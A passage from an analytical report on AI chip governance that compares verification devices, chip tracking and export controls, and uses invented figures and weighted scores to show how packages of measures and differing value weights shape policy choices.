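Its forecast for data centres is more hopeful than Ansari's estimate of 5.5 to 8 years for on-chip mechanisms, mainly because it doesn't depend on new chips. Harack and colleagues propose putting verification devices in the network equipment around the chips:

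1. The device computes a short code from the data passing through the network. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if someone altered them.
2. The other state receives the code.
3. Later, the owner supplies the original data to a neutral data centre that both states have built and inspected.
4. The neutral centre confirms that the data match the code and tests whether the work followed the agreed rules. Only the result leaves the building.

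The devices could use older manufacturing processes, which would make it easier for both sides to inspect or jointly produce them. The report suggests that states might design, build and deploy such devices in as little as several months, but says the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown. Chip tracking would still be necessary, because a network device can't monitor an undeclared data centre. The report recommends better tracking of chips and chipmaking equipment as one of the first joint steps.

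More ambitious goals change the ranking again. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) examines five plans that would halt some AI development. One would stop production of new AI chips worldwide. For that plan, monitoring factories matters more than monitoring customers, and rival states could use satellite images and electricity data to check from outside whether the factories had closed.

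Barnett and colleagues rate hardware-based location tracking as having low readiness, whereas Ansari considers software-based location checks nearly ready. They probably disagree partly because Barnett and colleagues have stronger, tamper-resistant hardware in mind. An assessor who copied either rating without checking which version it described could easily reject a usable measure or accept an unproven one.

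### Why options should also be judged as packages

Some measures have little value alone. *The Green Book 2026* gives the example of railway signals, which have no separate value that anyone could usefully calculate, because passengers benefit only when stations, track and signals all work together. Similarly, chip tracking can expose diversion, but it prevents further diversion only if an export control lets officials stop the next delivery.

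Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want governments to be able to pause large training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they argue that a system for doing this is liable to fail if it lacks any one of technical limits, tracing or legal rules. That may be right for a worldwide pause, which one uncontrolled cluster could defeat. It is too strong a claim for export controls, which have reduced China's supply of AI chips for several years without compulsory tracking.

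Checks also differ in what they verify. Avellar distinguishes between where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. A front company in Malaysia might pass a location check but fail a check of its owners. A respectable data centre could pass both while renting its chips to a Chinese developer, which only a check on use would reveal. Two checks that each miss 20% of violations will together miss 4% if they fail for unrelated reasons, but still 20% if the same false document defeats both.

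A strict rule on one route can push buyers to another. Suppose Chinese companies obtain 200,000 chips a year through smuggling and rent another 200,000 abroad. In this invented example, they replace most of what they lose if the other route stays open, but much less if governments restrict both:

| Measures | Chips blocked | Share replaced | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud rule only | 150,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
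| Tracking with enforcement only | 80,000 | 60% | 32,000 |
| Both | 230,000 | 20% | 184,000 |

Assessing the measures separately would credit them with a total of 92,000 chips, half of what they achieve together. The result depends on the share of lost chips that buyers replace, so an assessor would need to find out whether buyers rent more when smuggling becomes harder and smuggle more when renting becomes harder.

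A package of measures can also provide less benefit than the sum of its parts. If customer checks and location reports catch the same smugglers, the second adds little. All the measures also need the same officials at BIS. Suppose 100 officials are available, and three measures with benefits of 10, 6 and 5 need 60, 50 and 50 of them. The first measure has the highest benefit per official, but choosing it leaves only 40 officials, too few for either of the others. Choosing the other two uses all 100 and gives a total benefit of 11. The Government Analysis Function warns that ranking options by benefit per unit of cost can miss the best combination in this way, and that no method captures every interaction between options.

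### Facts and weights in the dispute over chips

People who favour restriction, sales or verification often argue as if they differed mainly in their values. A hypothetical example can separate values from facts by assuming that three policies would all work as designed and rating their results from 0 (the worst plausible outcome) to 100 (the best). Adding the scores is more defensible here because all three policies are workable.

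| Policy | Less Chinese compute in three years | Stronger American chip industry in ten years | Better prospects for a verifiable treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict sales ban | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Capped and tracked sales | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Chips in return for inspections | 30 | 60 | 90 |

Each group gives 70% of the weight to the result it cares about most. Supporters of restriction and of sales give 10% to the treaty, while supporters of verification give 10% to the American chip industry. Each group gives the remaining 20% to the third result.

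| Group | Sales ban | Capped sales | Chips for inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of restriction | **73** | 48 | 42 |
| Supporters of sales | 48 | **68** | 57 |
| Supporters of verification | 36 | 44 | **75** |

Here all three groups agree on the facts and differ only in their weights. But new facts could change their choices:

- **Chinese chip production.** Suppose American sales turned out not to slow Chinese chipmakers. The ratings for the American chip industry might then become 80 for the ban, 50 for capped sales and 40 for chips in return for inspections. Supporters of sales would now prefer the ban, by 76 points to 47. Supporters of verification would not change their choice.
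- **Smuggling.** If so many chips got through that the ban's rating for Chinese compute fell from 90 to 50, even supporters of restriction would narrowly prefer capped sales, by 48 to 45.
- **China's willingness to admit inspectors.** If China would never agree, the treaty rating for chips in return for inspections might fall from 90 to 20. Supporters of verification would then prefer capped sales, by 44 to 36 for the ban and 26 for their original choice.

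Supporters of restriction, sales and verification disagree about both the facts and how to weigh the criteria. Supporters of restriction and of sales expect different futures for Chinese chip production, and supporters of sales give more weight to who supplies the market in ten years. Supporters of verification worry more about dangerous AI from any country, and their case depends on rivals' willingness to accept checks. The weights people choose can also influence which facts they find convincing, especially when their income or career depends on the answer.

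The Government Analysis Function tries to limit this problem by having experts judge how well each option performs and having the people responsible for the decision say how much each result matters to them. For chip tracking, engineers would estimate how often a smuggler could fake a chip's location, while elected officials would decide how much privacy or trade to give up to lower that rate. An engineer employed by Nvidia may know the most about the location check but also has an interest in the result, so the estimate should come with evidence and a second opinion. The engineers also can't say whether a Malaysian company's lost business should count as much as an American company's. Officials have to decide that openly, because leaving the Malaysian company's loss out of the calculation gives it a weight of zero.
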